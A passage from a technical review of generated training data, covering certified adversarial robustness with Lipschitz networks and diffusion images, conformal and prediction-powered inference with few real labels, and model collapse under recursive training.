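A large lead is little evidence of robustness without the limit on each layer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, October 2026), a review of these networks, compares two classifiers on the same image. A change to the image of size about 0.07 is enough to erase the ordinary network's lead of 10.2, while the Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

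Results for the two kinds of change are not comparable, because changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels moves the image a distance of 1.74, 12 times the radius of 36/255.

### Gains from 2021 to 2026

Sehwag and colleagues weighted real and generated images separately in the training loss and tuned the weights by search. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by up to 7.5 percentage points against changes limited per pixel and by up to 6.7 points against changes limited in total distance. Certified accuracy, measured with smoothing, rose by up to 7.6 points. Images from diffusion models helped more than those from generative adversarial networks. Selecting generated images by a robust detector's scores worked better than selecting them at random.

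Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, trained networks with built-in certificates on 30% real and 70% generated images in each pass through the training data. Their best networks reached certified accuracies of 41.78% for per-pixel changes of 8 levels and 69.05% at radius 36/255, which were 1.39 and 3.95 points above the best earlier results.

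Their largest gain on CIFAR-10, 5.28 points, overstates the benefit of generated images. It came from a network called SortNet, trained without dropout, a technique that limits memorization by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. Trained on real images alone, SortNet reached 36.50% without dropout and 39.72% with it, so generated images improved on the best real-only version by about 2 points.

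Later networks gained more. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 36/255 on real test images, including images from CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10, real images only | CIFAR-10, with generated images | CIFAR-100, real images only | CIFAR-100, with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT (Altstidl and colleagues, 2023) | 64.4% | 69.1% | 32.9% | 36.6% |
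| BRONet (2025) | 70.6% | 78.3% | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters (2026) | 73.2% | 79.2% | 44.1% | 51.2% |

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRONet, whose new layers preserve distances without the iterative approximations that some earlier designs needed. On CIFAR-10, 4 million generated images added 7.7 points, while the new layers and loss function added only 0.2 points over an older network when both used generated images.

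The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where 2 million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 37.6% to 40.7%. The ImageNet experiment used fewer than two generated images for every real one, compared with 80 in the CIFAR-10 experiment. This lower ratio may partly explain the smaller gain.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) made much larger networks practical to train. With 512 million parameters and generated images, LipNeXt reached 81.7% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a version with 2 billion parameters reached 41.2% without generated images. This was slightly more than BRONet reached with them, but the LipNeXt network was over 20 times as large. At radius 1, it certified only 22.4%, compared with about 64% for the best smoothing results.

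All these certificates assume that the software computes the limit on each layer correctly. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than this figure allows. One common method approaches a layer's limit from below, so stopping it early underestimates the limit and makes the certified radius too large. Generated training images do not cause this problem, but it affects how far a reported certified accuracy can be trusted.

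### How much the number and quality of images matter

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the largest experiment with adversarial training. They generated 300 million different images and trained their best classifier on about 500 million generated images, counting repeats, plus one real image for every seven generated ones. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about 3 points above the previous record, and Brau and colleagues still listed it as the best result in October 2026. Another classifier, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, which also beat the previous record, set using both real and generated images.

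To study scale, they trained networks of eight sizes on data from seven generator settings and fitted the test loss to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Both B and E depend on image quality, which they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares real and generated images through the features that a standard image network extracts from them, and lower is better.

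The quality of the generated images limits how much extra data can help. One diffusion model produced images with an FID of 35.54 when run for 5 steps and 1.82 when run for 20. With the worst images, extra data stopped helping sooner, and additional computation was better used mainly for a larger network. Even images with an FID of 1.76 gave a fitted E of 0.56, compared with 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images.

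Sehwag and colleagues, by contrast, found that FID did not predict which generator would help most. The findings are compatible because Bartoldson and colleagues mostly varied the settings of a single generator over a wide range of quality. A developer can reasonably use FID to reject poor settings, but should compare different generators by training a classifier on images from each and testing it on real images.

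The fitted curves also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The best classifier in the study used a little over 10²¹ operations, so this prediction extrapolates about a billionfold. It is good evidence that scaling up the present method is inefficient, but it cannot rule out a better method.

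Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself, which relies on the assumption that a small change to an image never alters its correct label. Three members of the research team, along with the language model GPT-4, tried to label the 2,629 altered images that had defeated the best classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them, about 7% of the test set, invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like another class. Without these images, the classifier's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. If people would correctly label all the altered images that did not defeat the classifier, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

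*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much more data improves certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite this figure when discussing generated images, but Prach and Lampert measured it on real ones. Prach and Lampert also report that the trend extends to larger datasets with additional images.

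Accuracy cannot keep rising by 5 points per doubling of the training data for long. Adding 4 million generated images to 50,000 real ones amounts to 6.3 doublings, which at that rate would add about 32 points and take BRONet past 100%. The generated images actually added 7.7 points, about as much as one and a half doublings, or roughly 95,000 more real images, would add at the same rate. This comparison is rough because the networks differ. It probably also understates the value of the generated images, since gains from real images would shrink as accuracy rises.

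Altstidl and colleagues found hardly any benefit beyond the first million generated images. Their best type of network reached a certified accuracy of 68.93%, 69.05% and 69.03% with 1, 5 and 10 million images, and they note that changing only the random seed can shift a result by 0.5 to 1 point. These results do not show the steady rise in certified accuracy with more generated images that Brau and colleagues describe.

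### Why a generator trained on the same images can help

The benefit of generated images is puzzling, since the generator has learned only from the 50,000 images that the classifier already has. Prach and Lampert prove that in some cases generated images can't help. In their example, each input is a list of numbers that are all +1 or −1, followed by one tiny number whose sign gives the label. The large numbers also determine the label, through an arbitrary rule that assigns a label to each combination. A classifier that reads the tiny number is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can erase that number with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to learn the label of each combination separately.

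The 22 large numbers have about 4.2 million combinations, so 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. The classifier can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%. The theorem applies to every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator and then trains a classifier on its output. Generated data can therefore help only if the generator is built on correct assumptions about how the real data vary.

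Photographs partly resemble this example. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 patterns that account for most of the variation among CIFAR-10 images, leaving about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on what remained still reached about 85% accuracy. A robust classifier can make little use of such faint signals, because small changes can overwrite them. It has to rely on stronger patterns, which make it harder to learn a rule that holds for new images.

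Robust classifiers also memorize their training images. One Lipschitz-bounded network had enough capacity to reach almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images, even at radius 1, but it did much worse on test images.

Generated images make memorization harder. In the 600-pass training runs of Altstidl and colleagues, training on real images alone used each image 600 times. Training on the mixture used each real image about 180 times and, with 5 million generated images, each generated image about 4 times. With 1 million, each generated image was still used only about 21 times, which may be why adding more made so little difference.

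The gains support this explanation because they were largest for networks with the biggest gap between training and test accuracy, and adding generated images nearly closed that gap. Removing dropout from SortNet lowered its best certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44% when it was trained on real images alone, but raised it from 41.32% to 41.78% when generated images were added. The generated images apparently served the same purpose as dropout, so the network could use its full capacity.

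LipNeXt shows a similar pattern as networks grow. Without generated images, enlarging the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowered certified accuracy at the larger radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images, the larger network reached 54.9% certified accuracy at that radius. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images and less robust on new ones. Altstidl and colleagues saw little sign of a decline during training. Their final networks were on average within half a point of the best saved version.

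Preventing memorization probably doesn't fully explain why generated images help. If it did, image quality should matter less than Bartoldson and colleagues found. Altstidl and colleagues compared mixtures of real and generated images for two types of network, and both did better when trained only on generated images than only on real ones. The generator probably adds useful assumptions about which images are plausible between its training images. No experiment in this section separates the effect of those assumptions from the effect of training on more varied images.

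### Beyond small changes to benchmark images

These experiments test on real images, so their results are sound evidence about CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but much weaker evidence about the photographs that customers upload. Even within a benchmark, they cover only small changes to the images, not fog or a new camera angle.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, study larger changes to images, though their study is not about generated data. They tested 36 existing image models, with training sets ranging from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on ImageNet classes. The changes included shifts in colour, overlaid geometric masks, image corruptions and artistic renderings. They measured how often a change made a model mislabel an image it had previously labelled correctly.

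On average, models with ten times as much training data had failure rates 3.2 points lower. Much of this difference reflected model size, since larger models tend to be trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two factors, ten times the data was associated with a failure rate only 0.46 points lower, compared with 12.5 points for ten times the parameters. The selection of images seemed to matter more than their number. The most robust model, with a failure rate of 10.3%, was trained on 142 million curated images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not match it. The 36 models also differ in design and training method, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of data. Still, they make it doubtful that the large gains from more images on CIFAR-10 would carry over to larger changes.

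Training against one kind of change may not protect against another, even a closely related one. Zimmerli and colleagues trained standard networks on images with geometric masks laid over them. The networks were robust to masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not to masks in new colours.

A generator also tends to reproduce the gaps in its training images. If the company trains one on 50,000 daylight photographs, it will mostly produce more daylight photographs, however many the company samples, so night-time uploads will remain in or near the uncovered region. A test set from the same collection has the same gap, so certified accuracy could rise from 70% to 78% without any improvement on night-time images.

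## Statistical guarantees from many generated and few real examples

The company needs labelled examples from customers to learn how its image filter handles their photographs, including those taken at night. Labels are expensive, so it may have a few dozen such examples and an almost unlimited supply of generated ones. Several statistical methods combine the two to give a guarantee about real data without assuming the generator is good. The guarantee comes from the real examples, so their number limits what the company can claim.

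### Conformal prediction and its minimum sample

Conformal prediction, the usual way to get coverage guarantees, starts from a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly. One such score is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to y. To get coverage of at least 1 − α, the company takes three steps.

1. It computes the score of each of m real calibration examples with its correct label.
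2. It sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up.
3. For a new input, it returns every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The proof requires only that the calibration examples and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the m + 1 cases is equally likely. This is a slightly weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. Under exchangeability, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1, so it is at or below the threshold with probability k/(m + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 99 examples and a 95% target, k is 95 and the coverage is 95/100.

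With 18 real examples and a 95% target, (1 − α)(m + 1) is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. The company can then guarantee 95% coverage only by returning every label or, if it is predicting a number, an unbounded interval. A 95% target therefore requires at least 19 real examples, a 99% target requires 99, and a 99.9% target requires 999. A separate guarantee for each class requires that many examples from each class.

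Nineteen examples still give an unreliable threshold, because the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains that the coverage from any one set is random, and that a beta distribution gives the sample size needed to control it. With 19 examples, the chance that coverage is below 85% is 0.85¹⁹, or about 4.6%. With 999 examples, coverage is between about 93.6% and 96.3% in 95% of draws. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) finds that the usual guarantee is a poor indicator of achieved coverage when calibration data are scarce, and changes the threshold rule to allow for this. The company can be 95% confident that its own filter covers at least 95% of cases if it sets the threshold at the largest of 59 real scores,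 since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

### Calibrating on generated images

Suppose the company calibrates on 1,000 generated images instead. Coverage on new generated images is at least 95%, but coverage on real images can be lower by as much as the total variation distance between the real and generated scores. This distance is never larger than the distance between the real and generated images, and can be much smaller. For example, a compression trace that distinguishes generated images from real ones doesn't lower coverage unless it changes the scores.

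In *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025) measured this loss on 30 ImageNet classes, using 1,000 Stable Diffusion images per class. At a 95% target, the answer sets contained the right label for 95.2% of real cigarette lighters, 56.7% of Siberian huskies and 0.6% of admirals. The admiral result implies a distance of at least 0.94 between the scores. ImageNet's admiral is a butterfly, but the prompt was only "A photo of a" followed by the class name, so the generator may well have drawn naval officers. Switching to FLUX, a newer generator, lowered coverage for lighters to 67.0% and raised it for papillon dogs from 83.6% to 99.9%. Such changes would be hard to predict by looking at the pictures.

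### Limiting the damage a bad generator can do

Synthetic-powered predictive inference (SPI) uses both kinds of scores. For each rank among the real scores, it calculates a window of ranks where that score would probably fall among the generated scores if the two distributions were the same. It maps the new case's score to a nearby generated score within the window for its rank, and then applies the threshold from the generated data. Bashari and colleagues show that this procedure reduces to a simple rule:

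threshold = the generated-data threshold, but no lower than the a-th smallest real score and no higher than the b-th.

The positions a and b depend only on the two sample sizes, the target and the chosen window width. By the ranking argument above, coverage is then between a/(m + 1) and b/(m + 1), however bad the generator is. These bounds hold even if the company looks at its real examples before deciding which generated ones to keep, provided it fixes in advance how many to keep.

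The main experiment used 15 real images per class. At a 95% target, a is 15 and b is 16, so the guaranteed coverage is 15/16 = 93.75%. Because a 16th score counts as infinite, the rule takes the larger of the generated-data threshold and the largest real score.

A company that accepts 93.75% coverage could get it without a generator by using the largest of its 15 real scores as the threshold. Bashari and colleagues' real-only method does this at a 90% target, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives coverage on real images and, in brackets, the average number of labels returned out of 30.

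| Class | Generated images only | SPI | Largest real score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral | 0.6% (3.6) | 93.6% (5.8) | 93.6% (5.6) |
| Siberian husky | 56.7% (2.3) | 94.1% (4.2) | 94.1% (4.0) |
| Magpie | 93.6% (1.9) | 95.7% (3.1) | 93.5% (3.0) |
| Lighter | 95.2% (3.9) | 96.8% (5.8) | 94.2% (5.4) |

With 15 real images, the standard method at a 95% target always returns all 30 labels. SPI returns three to six for these classes, but nearly all of that reduction comes from lowering the guarantee to 93.75%. The generated images mainly make coverage more stable. Across 100 repetitions, the standard deviation of coverage for magpies was about 6 percentage points with real images only and about 2 with SPI. For huskies and admirals, where the generated images were poor, the standard deviation stayed at about 6.

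A bad generator reduces coverage more at a 90% target, where the same settings give a = 13 and guarantee only 13/16 = 81.25%. Average coverage for huskies fell to 80.4%, which is within sampling error of the bound. In exchange, the answer sets shrank from 4.0 labels to 2.4.

Bashari and colleagues also prove that coverage is close to the target when real and generated scores are similar. Their bound subtracts the window parameter from the target. That parameter was 0.4 in these experiments, so the bound guarantees only 55% coverage at a 95% target, even with a perfect generator. They regard this as an extreme case, and the experiments support that view, but a company could promise only the worst-case bound in a contract.

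### Extending the idea to other statistical procedures

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to hypothesis tests and other procedures. Its method, GESPI, runs an existing procedure three times: on the real data at error level α, on the real data at a looser level α + ε, and on the real and generated data together at level α. For conformal prediction, the final threshold is the median of the three. A hypothesis test rejects if the stricter real-data test rejects, or if both the looser real-data test and the pooled test reject.

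The error rate therefore never exceeds α + ε, whatever the generator produces. The result is always at least as informative as that of the strict real-data procedure and at most as informative as that of the looser one. With α = 5% and ε = 2%, for example, useful answer sets require at least 14 real examples instead of 19, and more generated data cannot lower that minimum.

Some extra error is unavoidable. If a method kept its error below α for every possible generated dataset, it would also do so when given made-up numbers, and with those it would be a method that uses only real data and has the same guarantee. Bashari and colleagues use this argument to prove that a real-data method can match any such procedure as closely as desired in the worst case. They call the extra error, ε, the "admission cost" of using generated data.

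In one experiment, the task was to withhold unreliable parts of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2. The data came from 10 proteins with known structures and up to 1,000 related proteins with errors estimated by AlphaFold2 itself. At a 5% target with ε = 5%, the real-data method withheld all of one test protein. GESPI withheld 85.6% of it, but accepted parts with large errors that made up about 7% of the protein. On another protein, GESPI reduced the withheld share from about 91% to 48% and accepted no parts with large errors. The guarantee also requires that at most half of any protein be badly wrong.

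Another experiment tested whether one language model beats another at mathematics, using 15 problems from one competition as the real data and 100 problems from other contests as the additional data. GESPI detected differences more often than the real-data test, and about as often as the looser test at 7%. When the researchers shuffled the two models' answers so that neither was better, the rate of false detections stayed near 5%. The additional problems did not have to match the real ones closely, as long as they favoured the same model.

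Generated data can also favour a false conclusion. Bashari and colleagues compared an image model's internal activity on two groups of pictures, neither of which showed animals. The activity was similar in both groups for real photographs but noticeably different for generated pictures. A test that used only the generated pictures very often reported a difference, while GESPI's error rate stayed below its 10% target.

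Chen and Li (2026), in *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, avoid the extra error by restricting what generated labels can affect. The generated labels help the system learn how wide each input's answer set should be, and a few trusted labels correct the bias in the generated ones. A separate trusted sample then sets the final threshold, so the overall coverage guarantee holds in full. On eight regression benchmarks, the answer sets were smaller and coverage was more even across inputs. The final sample must still contain at least 19 examples, the usual minimum for 95% coverage.

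### Generated labels for real inputs

A company that logs its traffic has plenty of real inputs and lacks only labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to let a model label the inputs and use a small human-labelled sample to correct its bias. For a rate, the estimate is

(model's rate on all the inputs) + (human rate − model's rate on the checked inputs).

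Suppose a language model judges 50,000 real conversations and flags 4.0% as unsafe. People check another 1,000, chosen at random. The model flags 4.2% of these and people flag 5.0%, so the model's rate is 0.8 points too low. Adding this difference to the original 4.0% gives a corrected estimate of 4.8%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for a yes-or-no judge. If the judge and the people disagree on 2% of the checked conversations, the standard error is

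√(0.04 × 0.96/50,000 + (0.02 − 0.008²)/1,000) ≈ 0.46 percentage points.

The 1,000 human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000) ≈ 0.69 percentage points, and reducing that to 0.46 would take about 2,300 human labels. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, so judging millions more conversations would reduce the standard error only to 0.45.

The judge helps only if disagreements are rare compared with the thing being counted. In this example, a disagreement rate above about 4.7% would make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A judge that agrees with people 95% of the time would therefore be no use for measuring a 5% rate in this way. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the judge's labels by a weight λ, chosen from the data:

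λ × (judge's rate on all inputs) + (human rate − λ × judge's rate on checked inputs).

Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary human estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, even if the judge is biased. In the example, the best λ is about 0.83, which lowers the standard error to 0.44.

Weighting is guaranteed not to hurt only when samples are large. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that the method can do worse than human labels alone when those labels are very few, and sets a minimum of 15 human labels. In about 3.7 million simulated trials across nine statistical tests, its corrected procedures kept false positives at the intended rate even when several judge biases occurred together. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered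 Inference* (2026) adapts the correction to search results, where people label single documents but quality is measured over a whole query. It validated the method on a public benchmark and in a live comparison on a production system.

All of this requires the 50,000 conversations to be real. *PERRY* (2025) notes that in prediction-powered inference the model only labels a large set of observations. If the conversations were generated and the judge flagged 2.0% of them, the same formula would give 2.8%. The human sample corrects for the judge's mistakes on real conversations, but not for generated conversations being milder.

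In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) paired each real trial of a robot arm with a simulation of the same set-up. They scored the arm on 60 real objects, simulated the same objects, and added up to 700 simulated ones. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Compared with using real trials alone, the simulations reduced the hardware work needed to reach that width by over 25%. For a second control program, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When they tested that program from only three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations gave no benefit.

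The intervals are valid at any sample size if the additional simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones. In this experiment, the additional objects came from a separate collection that the researchers had filtered for similarity, so the condition held only approximately. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a cleaner design for robot tests, which draws all the set-ups from one distribution and randomly selects some for real trials. Badithela and colleagues also tested a related method from self-driving research, using one simulator as the "real world" and another as the simulation. That method's intervals were not guaranteed for small samples, and they contained the true value less often as the number of simulations grew.

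### How many real examples a claim needs

Prediction-powered inference is poorly suited to very rare failures. If the judge and the people agree on all 1,000 checked conversations, the formula estimates zero uncertainty in the correction, yet the judge could still be missing failures in up to 0.3% of conversations. The 0.3% limit comes from the rule of three: if n independent real trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

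The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n requests when the true failure rate is p, which is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the company needed about 3,000 real requests without a failure to support its 0.1% claim. A 0.01% claim needs about 30,000. If one request fails, the 0.1% claim needs about 4,700 requests in total, and if two fail, about 6,300. The company has to fix the number of requests in advance, because continuing until the result looks good enough would invalidate the confidence level.

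A good filter can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the claimed limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the rate is 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

Generated tests can only slightly reduce the number of real trials needed if the guarantee must hold for any generator. Suppose the company applies GESPI to the 0.1% claim with α = 5% and ε = 5%. The looser real-data test must still pass at the 10% level, which takes about 2,300 trials without a failure. The company saves at most 700 trials, and its worst-case confidence drops from 95% to 90%.

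The trials must also be the kind of case the claim describes. Supporting the claim that a filter misses fewer than 0.1% of harmful requests takes about 3,000 harmful requests. If 1% of traffic is harmful, people would have to label about 300,000 randomly chosen requests to find that many. They could label far fewer if a judge first picked out the requests likely to be harmful, but the sample would then leave out harmful requests that the judge fails to recognise, and the filter may miss those too.

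All these calculations assume that the real sample represents later use. Requests from the same customer tend to resemble each other, so 3,000 requests from 30 customers can contain much less information than 3,000 independent ones. If each customer's requests all succeed or all fail together, the company has only 30 trials, and the rule of three gives a limit of 10%. The sample can also go out of date when the company enters a new market or attackers learn what the filter lets through. Similarly, a threshold set on public chat data may not suit customers who write differently. More generated data or a better judge cannot correct an unrepresentative sample, because these methods all treat the real sample as the truth.

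## Studies of models trained repeatedly on generated data

The methods so far involve one round of generation, in which a generator learns from real data and writes examples for one system. Generators can also learn from the output of earlier generators, either by design or because the web pages a developer collects already contain generated text. If the company retrains its request generator every quarter on requests written by the previous version, errors can build up from one round to the next. This process is known as model collapse. Researchers disagree about how serious it is, partly because they use the term for several different things.

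### How repeated sampling loses information

Suppose a normal distribution is fitted to 100 real values, then repeatedly refitted to 100 new values drawn from the latest fit. If the variance estimate divides by the sample size, each fit multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, because the values in a sample lie slightly closer on average to their own mean than to the true mean. After 100 fits, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

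The standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, keeps the expected variance constant but does not prevent the loss of variance in a typical run. The median falls to about 36% of the original, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average up. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 even with the corrected estimate. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) find the same difference between typical and average behaviour when the true mean is known. The variance almost certainly ends up close to zero, but its expected squared error grows without limit.

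Extreme values disappear fastest. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean does not change, the share of values more than three original standard deviations above the mean drops from about 1.3 in 1,000 to about 3.5 in 10 million.

A similar calculation applies to separate kinds of request. Suppose one real request in 1,000 mixes two particular languages. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing none of them. A model that sets probabilities only by counting what it has seen would then give this kind a probability of zero and never produce it again. Even if the first sample includes some, a later sample can contain none, so the chance of having lost the kind rises to about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. With samples of 10,000, the chance of losing it in the first round is below 0.01%. Neural networks can give some probability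 to things they have not seen, so a model that only counts is a pessimistic approximation of them.

These losses matter for guarantees because they barely change averages. If a filter trained on the generator's output goes from always right to always wrong on this kind of request, its overall failure rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but that increase alone equals the whole of a claimed 0.1% failure rate. Each kind of request that the generator stops producing also enlarges the uncovered region in the density-ratio bound.

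### A language model fine-tuned on its own output

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied. They attribute collapse to finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and imperfect training.

They tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on the real test set from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. The model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the original training text, which gave a dataset of the same size. The next model trained on that dataset, and the process continued for nine generations,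 with five separate runs.

Shumailov and colleagues found that when no original data remained in training, later models predicted real text less well than the first, though they still learned part of the task. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, they saw only minor degradation. Those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

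The first model also scored the text that later models wrote. Over the generations, more of the text was highly probable under the first model, but there was also a growing tail of text that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church-building, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases did not help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

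Part of the narrowing may come from using beam search to generate the text. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it favours common text even when the underlying model still covers the rare cases.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement, which discards the old data at each round, with accumulation, which adds each round's generated data to all the earlier data, including the original real set.

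Their theory uses linear regression with d input variables. Each round supplies T examples whose labels contain noise of variance σ². The first model's expected squared error on real data, leaving out the noise in the test labels, is E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1). After n rounds,

error with replacement = n · E₁,

error with accumulation = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E₁ ≤ (π²/6) · E₁ ≈ 1.64 · E₁.

When each round's generated data replace the earlier data, the noise in every round has its full effect on the fitted model. When the data accumulate instead, round i's data make up only 1/i of the training set when they are added, so their noise moves the model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times the first-round error E₁ with replacement and 1.63 times E₁ with accumulation.

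Generating more data each round is a weaker remedy. If the developer discards the old data but generates i times as much at round i as in the first round, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 5.2 after 100 rounds and grows without limit. Xu and colleagues prove for a broad class of models that purely generated datasets must grow faster than linearly with the round number, and faster still if the estimates are biased. For estimating a mean, doubling the dataset every round keeps the expected squared error below twice its first value, but 20 doublings make the dataset about a million times larger.

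Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The loss on held-out stories rose in every configuration with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Replacement still did harm, though more slowly, when the generated datasets were as large as the accumulated ones, so dataset size alone does not explain the benefit of accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it shows the value of keeping the first dataset even when that dataset is model-generated.

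Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results on photographs of faces are less reassuring. They used a variational autoencoder, a generator that compresses each image to a short code and reconstructs it. When generated images replaced the earlier training data, the generated faces eventually became nearly identical. When generated images were added to the earlier data instead, the error rose much more slowly but did not level off. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they note that the model no longer seemed to generate glasses or accessories.

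The counting example predicts this loss, and it happened with all the real photographs still in the training set. The linear theorem could not have predicted it, because each round reuses the same inputs and generates only new labels, so no kind of input can disappear.

### Losses after a single round

A company that generates one dataset from a fixed generator avoids the growth in error over many rounds. It can still lose rare cases, because even the first sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of missing a one-in-1,000 request. Most of the decline in quality can even occur in the first round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the shapes of molecules, replacing the earlier data with newly generated data each round. The model became much worse in the first round on generated data and only slightly worse in later ones.

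Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, work out what missing rare cases do to the value of additional data. Rank the kinds of request from most to least common, and suppose that kind i has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1. A simple model handles a kind correctly once it has seen one example of it. If the generator produces only the k most common kinds, then after T generated examples the model's error on real requests is roughly

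T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1)), up to constants.

Generating more data reduces the first term but not the second. With β = 1.5 and k = 10,000, the missing kinds make up about 0.8% of real requests, and the error cannot fall below that however much data is generated. A generator trained on T₀ real examples covers roughly the first T₀^(1/β) kinds, so covering 10,000 of them takes about a million real examples. Settings that make a language model favour likely words reduce k further.

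The second term grows in proportion to the number of generations, but the plateau appears after only one generation. Dohmatob and colleagues observed the plateau in a small network trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The network trained on generated data failed to learn some divisors that a network trained on the original data had learned.

In this theory, even a small share of real data eventually ends the plateau, and the error then falls as if only the real examples counted. If 1% of the examples are real, the developer needs 100 times as many examples in total to reach the same error as with purely real data.

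*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) appears to conclude the opposite: as little as 1% generated data can do lasting harm. It also studies a single mixture of real and generated data, without repeated training. Real labels follow one linear rule and generated labels follow another. Let G be the average squared gap between the two rules' answers, and let p be the generated share of the data. With unlimited data, the model learns a blend of the rules with weight p on the generated one. Its answers differ from the real rule's by p times the gap, so its average squared error is about p²G.

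Adding more data in the same proportions does not reduce this error. Giving generated examples less weight removes it only if their weight shrinks to zero. But the error can be very small. At p = 1% it is 0.0001 × G, compared with 0.25 × G when half the data are generated. If G and the noise variance are both 1, it would take about 10,000 examples per input variable for the ordinary sampling error to fall to 0.0001. The result matters for developers who rely on adding data to reach a very low error, but it provides little evidence about whether a 1% share does noticeable harm at ordinary sample sizes.

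The penalty generally grows with model size when the generated rule is far from the real one. The theory predicts that this trend can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples, though the penalty does not disappear.

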